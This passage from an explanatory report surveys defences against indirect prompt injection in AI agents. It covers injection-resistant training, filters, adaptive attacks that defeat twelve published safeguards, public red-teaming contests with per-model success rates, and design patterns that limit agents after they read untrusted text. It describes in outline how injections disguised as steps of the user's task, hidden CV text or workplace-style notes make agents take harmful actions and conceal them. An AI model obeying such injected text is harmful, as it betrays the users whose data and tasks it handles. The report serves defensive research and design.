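In OpenAI's summary, the model's win rate in chat against the older o1 model fell from 71 to 66 percent and its user preference score fell from 46 to 40 percent, although the table with these results appears under the heading "No capability regressions". Its results in science and mathematics did not get worse. A company might well accept the losses in chat and user preference.

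Researchers are still looking for cheaper ways to produce training examples of this kind. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (October 2026) combines two conflicting text-processing instructions and uses a program to carry out each one. This produces a correct and an incorrect answer without needing a language model to judge them.

### SecPO

*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, October 2026) traced the weakness of Meta-SecAlign to two causes. One is in the loss shown earlier, which compares the new model with the original model on the same injected text. This comparison is meant to keep the new model useful, but the original model obeys injections, so staying close to it also preserves some of the behaviour that training should remove.

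SecPO replaces π₀(*y* | *x*) with π₀(*y* | *x*′), where *x*′ is the same input without the injection. This is a much better standard because the original model's answer to clean text is useful and unaffected by the attacker. The clean text is always available because the researchers add the injections themselves.

The other cause was that Meta-SecAlign trained on weak, ready-made attacks. In SecPO, one language model proposes eight injections for each example, and another scores how fully the model being trained obeys them. The strongest injection becomes the starting point for the next round. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, the example goes into training with the strongest injection found. This took 18 hours on 16 of Nvidia's H200 processors for Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers then reused the saved injections to train a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B.

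The next table gives attack success rates for Qwen3.6-27B on four fixed sets of attacks. The SEP test, described earlier, moves a question into the data and here uses six attack templates. AgentDyn and DTaP-Bench are newer tests for agents.

| Fixed set | Unprotected | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP | 98.9% | 2.9% | 1.8% |
| AgentDojo | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| AgentDyn | 22.0% | 4.8% | 0.0% |
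| DTaP-Bench | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |

On AgentDojo, even the "unprotected" model had sandwiching. Utility was 89.7 percent for that model, 87.6 percent with Meta-SecAlign and 90.7 percent with SecPO, so the extra protection did not come from refusing tasks. This protection is striking because the training examples were all single exchanges, without agents or tool calls.

Meta-SecAlign did nearly as well as SecPO on the first three tests, but it gave the same model almost no protection on DTaP-Bench, which uses stronger injections in more realistic tasks. The gap was wider still when attackers adapted to each model on AgentDojo, where they succeeded 78.8 percent of the time against Meta-SecAlign and 8.8 percent against SecPO.

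Injections that concern the user's own task are particularly hard to resist. In one DTaP-Bench case, the user asks for a medical diagnosis and the attacker injects a request for a plausible but wrong one. Across 481 cases of this type, attacks succeeded in 55.1 percent with Meta-SecAlign and in 12.3 percent, or about 59 cases, with SecPO.

Chen and colleagues also report rates on DTaP-Bench of 20.8 percent for GPT-5.5 and 8.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. These rates are a poor basis for ranking the models because the software around each model was different. SecPO also assumes that this software marks untrusted text for the model, and that the agent never needs to follow an instruction in that text.

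SEP's usual scoring method can overcount successful attacks because it searches the answer for a telltale word, and will find "cat" inside "indicate". SecPO checked 1,024 answers by hand and found that this method had wrongly counted 67 as successful attacks. SecPO instead used three language models as judges and required all nine of their verdicts to agree.

### Filters and false alarms

A filter is a separate model, usually a small one, that reads outside text and estimates how likely it is to contain an injection. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the surrounding software removes the text or stops the task. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text. Builders can add a filter to a model they cannot retrain, so filtering is the most practical option for many of them.

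Debenedetti and colleagues tested a filter from the security company ProtectAI on AgentDojo. The filter checked every tool result, and the software stopped the agent at the first alarm. Attack success with GPT-4o fell to about 8 percent, but the share of user tasks completed under attack also fell, from 50 to 21 percent. Some of this loss was unavoidable, since stopping the agent to block a real attack also ends the user's task. But the filter flagged so many harmless results that the agent completed far fewer user tasks even when there was no attack.

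False alarms matter because harmless documents vastly outnumber malicious ones. Suppose a company's assistant reads 100,000 harmless documents and ten malicious ones. A filter with a 1 percent false-alarm rate flags 1,000 of the harmless documents. If it also catches nine of the malicious ones, fewer than one in a hundred flagged documents is an attack. Checking them all at a minute each would take a person almost 17 hours. Someone who finds nothing wrong with the first hundred may stop looking carefully, and the company may then raise the threshold or switch the filter off.

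False alarms become more likely as tasks get longer. Some AgentDojo tasks need 18 tool calls. If a filter has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm on each result, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99¹⁸, or about 17 percent. A filter that stops the agent at every alarm would then make about one in six of these tasks fail even without an attack.

Real filters have wrongly flagged far more than 1 percent of harmless texts when those texts resemble attacks. *InjecGuard* (2024) introduced NotInject, a set of harmless texts containing words common in attacks, such as "ignore", which a person might use when asking which dashboard warnings they can safely ignore. None of the four open-source detectors tested classified more than 60 percent of these texts correctly, where guessing would give 50 percent. They had apparently learned to react to the words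 rather than to the text's purpose. The false alarm rate would be lower on ordinary documents, because NotInject contains only difficult cases.

Newer filters raise fewer false alarms. *Safety Reconstructed* (September 2026) ran several general safety filters on NotInject and grouped the results by the number of suspicious words in each text. With three such words, the false-alarm rate was 10.6 percent for Granite, 3.5 percent for Qwen3Guard and 2.7 percent for WildGuard. LLaDA-Guard, the paper's own filter, raised no false alarms. However, NotInject contains no attacks, so a filter that approved everything would also get a perfect score, and these figures don't measure how many injections the filters would catch.

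The same text can be harmless for one agent and dangerous for another. A security company's agent may have good reason to analyse an injection that a travel company's agent should never act on. In *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, a Microsoft paper from November 2026, Copty, Haiby and colleagues therefore gave a detector a profile of the agent's purpose, permitted tools and limits. The detector examined what the agent had done in more than 10,000 AgentDojo runs.

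AUROC measures the detector's performance as the probability that it gives a randomly chosen bad run a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The detector scored 0.843 without information about the agent, 0.897 with the agent's raw configuration and 0.949 with the profile. AlignmentCheck, an existing monitor that looks for hijacked goals, scored 0.909.

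The profile clearly helps, but AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, so a company cannot use it to work out how many false alarms it would get at the threshold it uses. A detector that examines finished runs may also raise the alarm only after the email has gone out.

Copty and colleagues also tested filters that clean a text instead of rejecting it. One filter, DataFilter, reads the user's request together with the outside text and tries to delete only the injection, so the agent can keep working. Adding the agent's profile to this kind of filter raised the protection rate from 78 to 85 percent, with similar utility. The filter still failed in the other 15 percent of cases, as Microsoft's classifier did in EchoLeak.

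### How far to trust a fixed test

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 papers on prompt injection published up to October 2025. Of the 37 that described attacks, 14 used automated searches for effective wording. Tests of safeguards still relied mainly on handwritten templates, which Wang and colleagues think creates a "false sense of security".

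They also found that the usual benchmarks overstate how well safeguards work when they make an agent disregard outside text. In most test tasks, the user's request contains everything the agent needs, so ignoring other text does little harm to its performance. Real tasks often depend on outside information, as in the earlier example of emailing whoever organised the day's first meeting. Wang and colleagues built a benchmark of such tasks and tested eight safeguards, some of them outside the model. None combined strong protection with high utility and short delays.

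A score of zero on a fixed set is also weaker evidence than it seems. If no attack succeeds in *n* independent attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The version of AgentDojo used for SecPO has 949 combinations, which gives an upper limit of about 0.3 percent. This is optimistic, because the combinations reuse the same goals and wording and so are not independent. More importantly, the limit applies only to attacks chosen in the same way as those in the test, and an attacker has no reason to choose them that way.

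Fixed attack sets are still useful for comparing versions of a system because they are cheap and repeatable. Running all 629 AgentDojo combinations on GPT-4o cost about 35 dollars in 2024. If attack success rises from 2 to 10 percent after an update, the developer can look for the cause before releasing it. A high success rate is also good evidence of weakness, since an attacker could use the same texts. But a low rate can't support a claim that the system is safe, because it shows only that the system resists attacks its developers already knew about.

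## Experiments with attackers who adapt, and public contests

Builders choose their safeguards first, and attackers then look for a way past them. An attacker can open an account with the same product, see which attacks fail and revise them. Tests that use a fixed set of attacks don't include this revision.

Computer security has long assumed a well-informed opponent, as in Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of open design. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) cite an older version of the idea, published by Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. They also draw on experience with image recognition, where small changes to a picture can make a program misclassify it. Researchers published many defences against such changes at leading conferences, and others regularly broke them with variants of simple, known attacks. Nasr and colleagues think tests of language models are now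 worse than tests of image classifiers were a decade ago, because researchers often reuse old attack texts or run a general attack program without adapting it to the defence.

An attacker can test attacks on their own account and send the victim only the version that works. An attack that requires a single email, as EchoLeak did, could still follow many failed attempts. Testing this way also weakens the monitoring that David C recommends, because the failed attempts never reach the victim's logs. Only the company running the service could notice them.

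### Twelve safeguards and four kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published safeguards. The developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

All the attacks followed the same loop. The attacker proposes some texts, scores how close each comes to the goal, keeps the best and uses them to write the next batch. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways:

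- Gradient methods use the model's internal values to calculate which changes to the text would help.
- In reinforcement learning, a second language model writes the attacks and learns from the scores.
- In a search attack, a language model produces variations on the most successful texts so far.
- More than 500 people took part in an online contest, relying on their own ingenuity.

For each safeguard, the researchers chose the methods they thought most likely to work. The table shows the success rates of the automated attacks.

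| Safeguard | How it works | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text in the prompt | Above 95% |
| Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised prompt against jailbreaks | 96–98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to separate prompt and data | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model on right and wrong answers | 96% |
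| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter the text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters the text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a secret test task | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its tool calls | 76–95% |

Spotlighting and sandwiching are the clearest examples of how misleading a fixed test can be. Against these safeguards, AgentDojo's supplied attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time, but the search attack succeeded more than 95 percent of the time on the same benchmark. The human contestants found 265 successful attacks against spotlighting and 178 against sandwiching.

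Many successful attacks presented the attacker's goal as a necessary step in the user's own task. Repeating the user's request does not stop these attacks, because the model already treats the attacker's goal as part of that request. The attack texts that got past filters often looked like ordinary workplace notes, as in EchoLeak, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of harmless text.

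Nasr and colleagues describe spotlighting as a method that uses delimiters, the form Hines and colleagues had advised against. The result from Nasr and colleagues therefore provides little evidence about other forms of spotlighting, such as encoding or datamarking with a fresh random mark for each request. Both might fail too, since neither stops a model from treating a plausible note as true, but they would need to be tested separately.

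Tests on MELON give a rough measure of how much it helps to keep a defence's design secret. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and raises an alarm if any tool call appears in both runs. Without any information about MELON, the search attack succeeded 76 percent of the time against an agent using Llama-3.3-70B. When given full details of the design, the attack soon found texts that took effect only in the first run, and its success rate rose to 95 percent.

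On a selected group of scenarios and safeguards, the search attack succeeded in 69 percent of cases, while the human contestants together succeeded in all of them. A safeguard that withstands an automated attack may therefore still fail against a person with a new idea. The result doesn't show that a typical person beats the program, because it compares one program with a large group of people. Nasr and colleagues also checked the successful attacks by hand.

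SecPO may be an exception to the results for training. In image recognition, the training that produced real resistance used attacks optimised against the model as it learned. SecPO comes closer to this than StruQ or Meta-SecAlign, which may be why it resisted adaptive attackers much better than Meta-SecAlign did. But those attackers succeeded less often against Meta-SecAlign than the ones Nasr and colleagues used, so stronger attackers would probably succeed more often against SecPO too.

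### What the high success rates leave open

Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers ample computing power to find out whether each safeguard could be broken. They argue that a safeguard that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day does not offer the kind of security that cryptography does. This is a fair standard for claims of robustness, but a builder may still value a safeguard that makes attacks harder, because many attackers will choose an easier target. The study does not help that builder much, because it did not try to measure how much effort each attack required. When attacking filters, the search also received the filter's confidence score, which a commercial product might not reveal.

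Each headline rate measures attacks on a single safeguard. Nasr and colleagues write that their attacks also got past several filters used together, but a product may combine filters with training, marking and limits on tool calls. All twelve safeguards depend on how a model responds to text, so the results are not direct evidence about software that blocks an agent from emailing strangers.

The rates also can't be used to rank the safeguards, because each test used the benchmark, model and attack suited to that safeguard. PIGuard's 71 percent therefore doesn't mean it is better than a filter with 90 percent. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks, which are most of the attacks researchers have found on the public web.

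### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The twelve safeguards were mostly additions to models, whereas a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan tested the models themselves, without filters. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results. The UK AI Security Institute, the US government's AI testing centre CAISI and several model makers helped with the contest, which offered $40,000 in prizes. NIST, which includes CAISI, regards such contests as a unique way to assess how AI systems hold up against attackers.

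The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. The agent used tools such as email or home controls in 18 scenarios, worked on code in 15, and operated a graphical interface through screenshots and clicks in eight. Each scenario began partway through a task. The participant controlled one piece of outside text, such as an email or a comment in a code file, and had to make the agent take a particular harmful action in its next turn.

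Usually, the attack also had to stay hidden from the user. In one scenario, the user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker wants it to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user sees a normal summary and misses the deadline. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the final answer revealed the attack. Most agents keep a log of their tool calls, but Dziemian and colleagues argue that the logs are so long that few users could find an attack in them.

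Participants produced 8,648 successful attacks, or 3.2 percent of attempts. Every model failed at least once. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate at 0.5 percent, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0 percent and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 1.3 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest at 8.5 percent. More capable models were not reliably safer. Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored around 85 percent on a difficult science test, but Kimi K2's attack success rate was 4.8 percent, little more than half of Gemini's.

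The requirement of secrecy lowers all these rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts, and its answer passed the second check in about 53 percent of those cases, which gives the 8.5 percent. Opus 4.5's answer passed the second check in 23.7 percent of such cases, so its overall rate of 0.5 percent implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2 percent of attempts. A company worried about deleted files would care more about the 2 percent than the 0.5 percent, since noticing the loss afterwards may not bring the files back.

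Attacks that beat strong models often worked on weaker ones. Dziemian and colleagues collected 2,679 successful attacks and tried them on every model. Those that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 percent of the time against the others, while none of those collected from Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, worked on Opus 4.5. One template, with only small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Attackers can therefore practise on other models without access to the victim's, and a company can't rely on an unusual choice of model for protection.

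Several features of the contest made attacks easier than they would be in practice. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which tool call to aim for, and the organisers had asked model makers to switch off their filters. Most models also ran without extended thinking, an optional stage of reasoning before the answer. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are within a single turn. This bound applies only to attackers of similar skill and persistence. Many participants were beginners, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate effect on the results.

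Anthropic proposed the contest, and its models did best. Participants saw only randomly assigned names for the models, so they could not go easier on one company's models. The random names do not prevent bias in the choice of scenarios.

### One attempt or a hundred

A low rate per attempt offers little comfort if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

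1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With Opus 4.5's rate of 0.5 percent, this gives about 39 percent over 100 attempts.

Real attempts are not independent, and results for the same model show how much this matters. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5, the document that reports its tests of the new model, includes results from Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark after one, ten and 100 attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the rates.

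| Attempts | Expected if independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63.0% |

The most likely explanation is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose that each attempt has a 7.5 percent chance of success in 63 percent of scenarios, and no chance in the rest. The average success rate would then be 4.7 percent after one attempt, 34 percent after ten and 63 percent after 100, which is very close to the reported results. Other mixes of success rates would also fit, and another hundred attempts or a different kind of attack might succeed in the 37 percent of scenarios where the first 100 attempts failed.

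The Arena's results fit this explanation too. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts across 37 scenarios, or 324 per scenario, and participants broke 13 of the scenarios (35 percent). If each attempt had an independent 0.5 percent chance of succeeding, and participants had spread their attempts evenly, they would have broken about 80 percent.

The formula therefore tends to overstate the risk from repeated attempts when it starts from an average over easy and hard scenarios. It can also understate the risk, because it does not account for attackers learning from failure. The benchmark uses attacks from an earlier contest, chosen because they had worked on several models, and nobody had rewritten them for Opus 4.5. The card also reports two sets of results, one for indirect injections only and one that adds direct attacks and jailbreaks, and The Decoder does not specify which it quotes. Anthropic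 expects determined attackers to do better if they have time to work on specific weaknesses.

### How 95 percent and 0.5 percent can both be right

The Arena's main figures are success rates per attempt, and they count every discarded draft as a failure. Nasr and colleagues looked at whether an attack had succeeded by the end of a long search. An attacker who breaks a target on the last of 200 attempts has a success rate of 0.5 percent per attempt and 100 percent for that target.

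Participants in the Arena broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios, although only 8.5 percent of their attempts succeeded. In an earlier Gray Swan contest, held in March and April 2025, attackers made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded in 62,000 of them, or 3.4 percent (Gray Swan, 2025). They still succeeded against every agent, according to *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI.

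The counting method does not explain everything. Anthropic also tested its models with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and human ideas. The next table compares two models without extended thinking or additional safeguards.

| Test | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, per attempt | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Shade, coding, 1 attempt | 0.7% | 29.9% |
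| Shade, coding, 200 attempts | 17.5% | 87.5% |
| Shade, graphical interface, 1 attempt | 0.71% | 28.4% |
| Shade, graphical interface, 200 attempts | 28.6% | 85.7% |

Sonnet 4.5 looks almost as safe as Opus 4.5 in the Arena, but a single attempt with Shade succeeds against it almost 30 percent of the time. Different scenarios and the Arena's secrecy requirement explain some of the gap. Even so, the 1.0 percent success rate of a crowd of mixed ability was clearly not an upper limit for a trained attacker making one attempt. The table also shows that the models differ. The attacker that broke Sonnet 4.5 in seven of eight coding scenarios failed against Opus 4.5 in most of them, even after 200 attempts.

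Which figure matters depends on the threat. For a law firm specifically targeted by an attacker, the more useful figure is the share of scenarios broken after many attempts, because one success is enough. For an injection on a public web page that thousands of agents will read, the success rate per attempt is more informative. If it works 0.5 percent of the time and 10,000 agents read it, the expected number of successes is 50, whether or not the attempts are independent.

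### Newer models and later rounds

Makers have reported large improvements since the Arena's first results, but also some reversals. With extended thinking, Opus 4.5 resisted every Shade attack in the graphical interface, even after 200 attempts and without additional safeguards. Anthropic then promised to develop stronger attacks. Its next system card, in February 2026, covered Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reports that, with extended thinking, a single attempt on a graphical interface succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, rising to 78.6 percent by the 200th attempt. Additional safeguards reduced the latter rate only to 57.1 percent. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all attacks.

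The new model may have been weaker in this setting, or the attacks may have been stronger. Either way, the earlier zero was poor evidence about the next result. That zero may also have come from a small test. All the 200-attempt rates for graphical interfaces in the Opus 4.5 card are multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests about 14 scenarios. If an attacker breaks none of 14 independent scenarios, the true share they could break could still be as high as 19 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

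A later result of zero successful attacks is better supported. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Anthropic's Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. The same calculation puts the upper limit on the success rate at about 2.3 percent. In a more general Gray Swan test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 2.0 percent of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5 percent for the earlier Opus 4.8. This is remarkable progress, but prompt injection still sometimes works outside the browser.

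OpenAI uses its own automated attacker, GPT-Red. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives results from August 2026 for three versions of GPT-5.6. Against the Sol version, direct attacks, which the user types, succeeded about 0.05 percent of the time. Indirect attacks, which a stranger places in an email or web page, succeeded 3.77 percent of the time, or roughly 75 times as often. The other two versions had indirect rates of 3.32 and 2.94 percent. These averages over attempts don't show how many scenarios a persistent attacker could break.

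In September, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. The same month, Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on an external benchmark of indirect injections. Both companies have an incentive to present their models well, and each compared its model with its own earlier ones. The models also change faster than outsiders can study them. Anthropic replaced Mythos 5.1 on 9 November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

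Repeating the contest with new scenarios and current models is one way to keep its results up to date. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the Arena in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. Results for Reflection's own model, Beam, show why such tests are still necessary. One fixed attack succeeded 3.1 percent of the time in an adapted version of AgentDojo, and a short warning in the prompt reduced this to 0.3 percent. Gray Swan then gave Shade up to 200 attempts in each of 85 coding and personal-assistant scenarios. Individual attempts rarely worked, but Shade found a successful attack in most scenarios.

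Reflection and other model makers are also sponsoring a three-week contest with large prizes for indirect injections against agents as companies deploy them. Participants attack the model along with its surrounding software, which the first Arena deliberately left out, so the results could show how much protection that software adds.

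## Arguments from design: limiting what an agent can do after reading untrusted text

Contests and adaptive tests measure how often attackers can fool a model. Another way to judge an agent is to assume an attacker has already fooled its model and work out what the attacker could then do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues took this approach in June 2025 and proposed six design patterns, or general plans for building an agent.

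The patterns share the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action, meaning one that harms the system or its surroundings. This covers tool calls and answers that do harm later, for example by leaking data through a link or misleading another agent.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues base their argument on which parts of a system can pass text to which others, and they ran no attacks. This kind of argument holds however an attack is worded, but a mistake in the software can invalidate it.

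### Six patterns

In the action-selector pattern, the model reads the user's request and picks from a list of actions that the builder wrote in advance. A shop's chatbot might be able to show a link to the customer's last order, open the password settings or open the payment settings. Ordinary software carries out the chosen action and never returns the result to the model, so instructions hidden in a web page or an order record have no effect. An attacker could still trick a customer into pasting in text that selects the wrong action, so every action on the list has to be safe. The builder also has to foresee everything customers will want.

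Plan-then-execute fixes the agent's actions before the model reads any results. For example, the calendar assistant's plan fixes two tool calls and leaves only the body of the email blank. The model writes the body after reading the calendar, so a stranger's entry cannot change the recipient but can still rewrite the message.

The protection depends on how much the plan specifies. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that commits to two harmless-looking commands, one to find files and one to move them. If the plan doesn't specify which files and folders to use, an injection can make the assistant find confidential files and move them to a public network drive. The plan therefore has to specify the important inputs to each tool, as well as which tools to use.

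The map-reduce pattern, named after a method of splitting a large computation into many small ones, uses a separate model without tools to read each document and return a tightly restricted result. Another component then combines the results. For example, if a user wants all of this month's invoices sent to the accounting department, one model per file answers yes or no to whether the file is an invoice, and a further model emails the matching files. An attacker could get a malicious file sent to accounting, but could do the same with a fake invoice. The malicious file cannot affect how other files are handled, provided that the model writing the email attaches the files without reading them. If it read them, the attacker's text would reach a model that can send email.

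#### Two models and a controller

Map-reduce is a special case of a design that Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed two years earlier. A privileged model has the tools but never reads untrusted content. A quarantined model reads untrusted content but has no tools. Between them is the controller, a piece of ordinary software that runs the tools and stores text under variable names. For the schedule, the steps are:

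1. The privileged model asks for today's calendar.
2. The controller fetches the entries, stores them as $VAR1 and tells the privileged model only that name.
3. The privileged model asks for $VAR1 to be turned into a readable schedule.
4. The controller gives the entries to the quarantined model and stores its answer as $VAR2.
5. The privileged model asks for an email to the boss with $VAR2 as the body.
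6. The controller inserts the text and sends the email.

The stranger's entry never reaches the model that chooses the actions, and the address comes from the user's request. The stranger can influence the body as much as before, because the quarantined model writes it after reading the entry. So for this task, the pattern gives the same protection as a fixed plan.

A design with separate privileged and quarantined models can also handle tasks that a plan with a fixed recipient cannot, such as emailing whoever organised the first meeting of the day. The quarantined model finds the organiser's address, the controller stores it as a variable, and the privileged model requests an email to that variable. However, the address comes from untrusted text, so a stranger might redirect the email to an address of their choice. The builder could have the controller check the address against the user's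 contacts.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes a worse case. The agent gives the quarantined model the user's private notes and an attacker's email, asks for a reply, and sends that reply to the attacker. The injection makes the quarantined model copy the notes into the reply. This leaks the notes without adding a tool call, because the plan already included sending the reply. The agent combines all three parts of the lethal trifecta, and splitting the model in two does not remove any of them.

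#### Programs and shorter contexts

In code-then-execute, the privileged model writes a complete program before the system reads any untrusted content. For the schedule, a three-line program reads the calendar, has a model without tools format the entries, and emails the result to the boss. The stranger can still alter the body of the email. A program can express tasks that a list of steps can't, such as sending a message to each of the user's regular collaborators, and software can track which of the program's values came from untrusted sources.

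In another of the paper's examples, an agent answers questions about a company's database. The model writes the database query and the code that analyses the results, but never reads the results. Text hidden in the database therefore cannot influence any model. However, the agent also cannot check whether its first query answered the question and, if it didn't, try another.

These patterns are mostly designed for trusted users. Context minimisation is for cases where the user may be the attacker, such as a customer who asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds text meant to obtain a large discount. The model first turns the customer's message into a database query for current offers. The software then deletes the message, including the text about the discount, from the model's input, and the model writes its answer from the query results alone.

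The customer can still influence the query, and anything else the model derived from the message may pass on an injection. In the paper's medical example, a model summarises a patient's symptoms, a doctor or a database supplies a diagnosis, and the model explains it to the patient. The summary may still contain an injection after the builder deletes the patient's message. The builder can delete the summary too, or restrict it to a form with no free text.

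### Screening job applicants

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the patterns to ten applications. One is an assistant that ranks job applicants, compares them and answers a recruiter's questions about their CVs.

In the naive design, the software puts the recruiter's question, the job requirements and all the CVs into a single prompt. An applicant can then hide instructions in a CV, as in David C's example. An instruction to ignore everyone who has worked for a certain company is more serious than one that promotes its author, because it changes how the model treats the other CVs.

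A safer design has the model write search queries based on the job requirements. Ordinary search software finds the CVs most similar to those queries and returns them to the recruiter, so no model that follows instructions reads them. An applicant can still tailor a CV to match the likely queries, but cannot discredit anyone else. Adding a feature that summarises the best candidates reintroduces the weakness, because an attacker can use the public job advertisement to get a CV into the top group, where the summarising model will read it.

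Similarity is also a crude way to judge applicants. With map-reduce, a separate model reads each CV and fills in fixed fields, such as years of experience and highest degree, or gives a score for each criterion. Software then ranks the applicants on those values.

For the summary, the paper uses the dual LLM pattern. The privileged model receives only the recruiter's question and the advertisement. It writes a sentence with gaps, such as "candidate X is the best because of Y more years of experience than the others", and a short program that calculates Y by subtraction. Quarantined models supply the numbers, each from one CV.

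Hidden text in a CV can still make a quarantined model report 30 years of experience for someone who has three. A recruiter can read an ordinary lie on the page and ask about it at interview, but hidden text leaves the visible CV accurate. The paper's comparison between boosting one's own ranking and submitting a particularly good-looking CV is therefore not quite right. The paper also suggests showing the recruiter the passage behind each number, which would expose the mismatch with the visible CV.

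### A coding agent that reads strangers' documentation

Another case study concerns an agent that reads online documentation, installs software packages and submits code. A malicious page could make the agent write insecure code, install a harmful package or leak secrets.

The simplest protection is to require the programmer's approval for sensitive actions, such as downloading a package. This interrupts the work and misses indirect attacks. Instead of downloading a harmful package itself, a hijacked agent can add a line of code that requires the package, and the programmer may install it when the program fails to run. The agent can also put a dangerous web request into the code it writes instead of making the request directly.

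A stricter design lets the agent use only trusted documentation and code when it performs sensitive actions. This is secure if the builder chooses the sources and tools well, but it excludes much of what programmers look up.

The safest design in the paper has a quarantined model read the documentation and convert it into a formal description of the available functions, with strict limits such as 30 characters for a function's name. The coding agent sees only this description, so it loses the explanations and examples that make documentation useful. An injection could still survive the conversion, though Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider this unlikely. In a commentary on the paper, Willison doubts that a 30-character limit is enough, because an inventive attacker might fit something dangerous into the name.

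*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) removes that opening by letting no free text through. The quarantined model may pass on only numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a list the builder wrote in advance. In 2023, Willison had already allowed choices from such a list, provided that software checked them.

One bug-fixing agent uses this principle. Its quarantined model reads a stranger's bug report and returns the type of bug, chosen from a fixed list, and the suspicious places in the code. It identifies each place by line numbers and by the file's position in a numbered list of the project's files. Software converts that position back into a file name, so the quarantined model never writes the name itself. The lists it returns also have a maximum length, because a long enough series of numbers could encode a message.

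A planning model with a clean copy of the code then proposes several repairs. A quarantined judge, which can read the bug report, returns only the number of the best repair. An attacker therefore cannot tell the agent to create a back door, but can still send it to the wrong file, which Jacob and colleagues regard as misinformation rather than prompt injection. The agent also fixes fewer bugs than one that reads the whole report.

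### Sandboxes and other practices for every agent

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also list practices that agents should adopt as far as possible, whichever pattern they use. The most important is sandboxing, which the NCSC also recommends for agents. Linux, for example, can sandbox a program by giving it a separate view of files, network and running processes.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why a coding agent needs limits on both file and network access. If the agent can reach any server, an attacker can make it send out the secret keys it finds. If it can change any file, it can easily escape the sandbox and gain network access.

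The paper also recommends narrow, purpose-built tools inside the sandbox, such as one that can only search for files, because an apparently harmless command may be able to start other programs.

Pirch and colleagues add that a sandbox works only if every relevant effect must pass through it. If the calendar assistant's code runs in a sandbox but its email tool does not, the sandbox will not stop the assistant from emailing a stranger. Even a complete sandbox cannot control the content of the traffic it permits. In the database example, a sandbox around the analysis code can stop that code from contacting outside servers, but the agent may still show the wrong person a chart containing private figures.

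The paper also recommends strict formats that software can enforce for the text models read or write. Formats work best together with separation. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) found that, on one fixed set of attacks, dividing the agent in two stopped far more attacks than strict formatting alone. Least privilege also applies, and the agent should show which data supports its answer where possible.

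Finally, the agent can ask the user to confirm sensitive actions. Willison predicted in 2023 that users would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible, and there is now some evidence for this. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approved roughly 93 percent of permission prompts, according to InfoQ (2026). Most of those requests were presumably harmless, so the figure does not prove that users approved them blindly. But someone who has approved the last 50 requests is unlikely to study the next one carefully. A sandbox also reduces the number of prompts, because the agent does not need to ask about actions that cannot do harm outside it. In Anthropic's internal use, the reduction was 84 percent.

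### What the argument takes for granted

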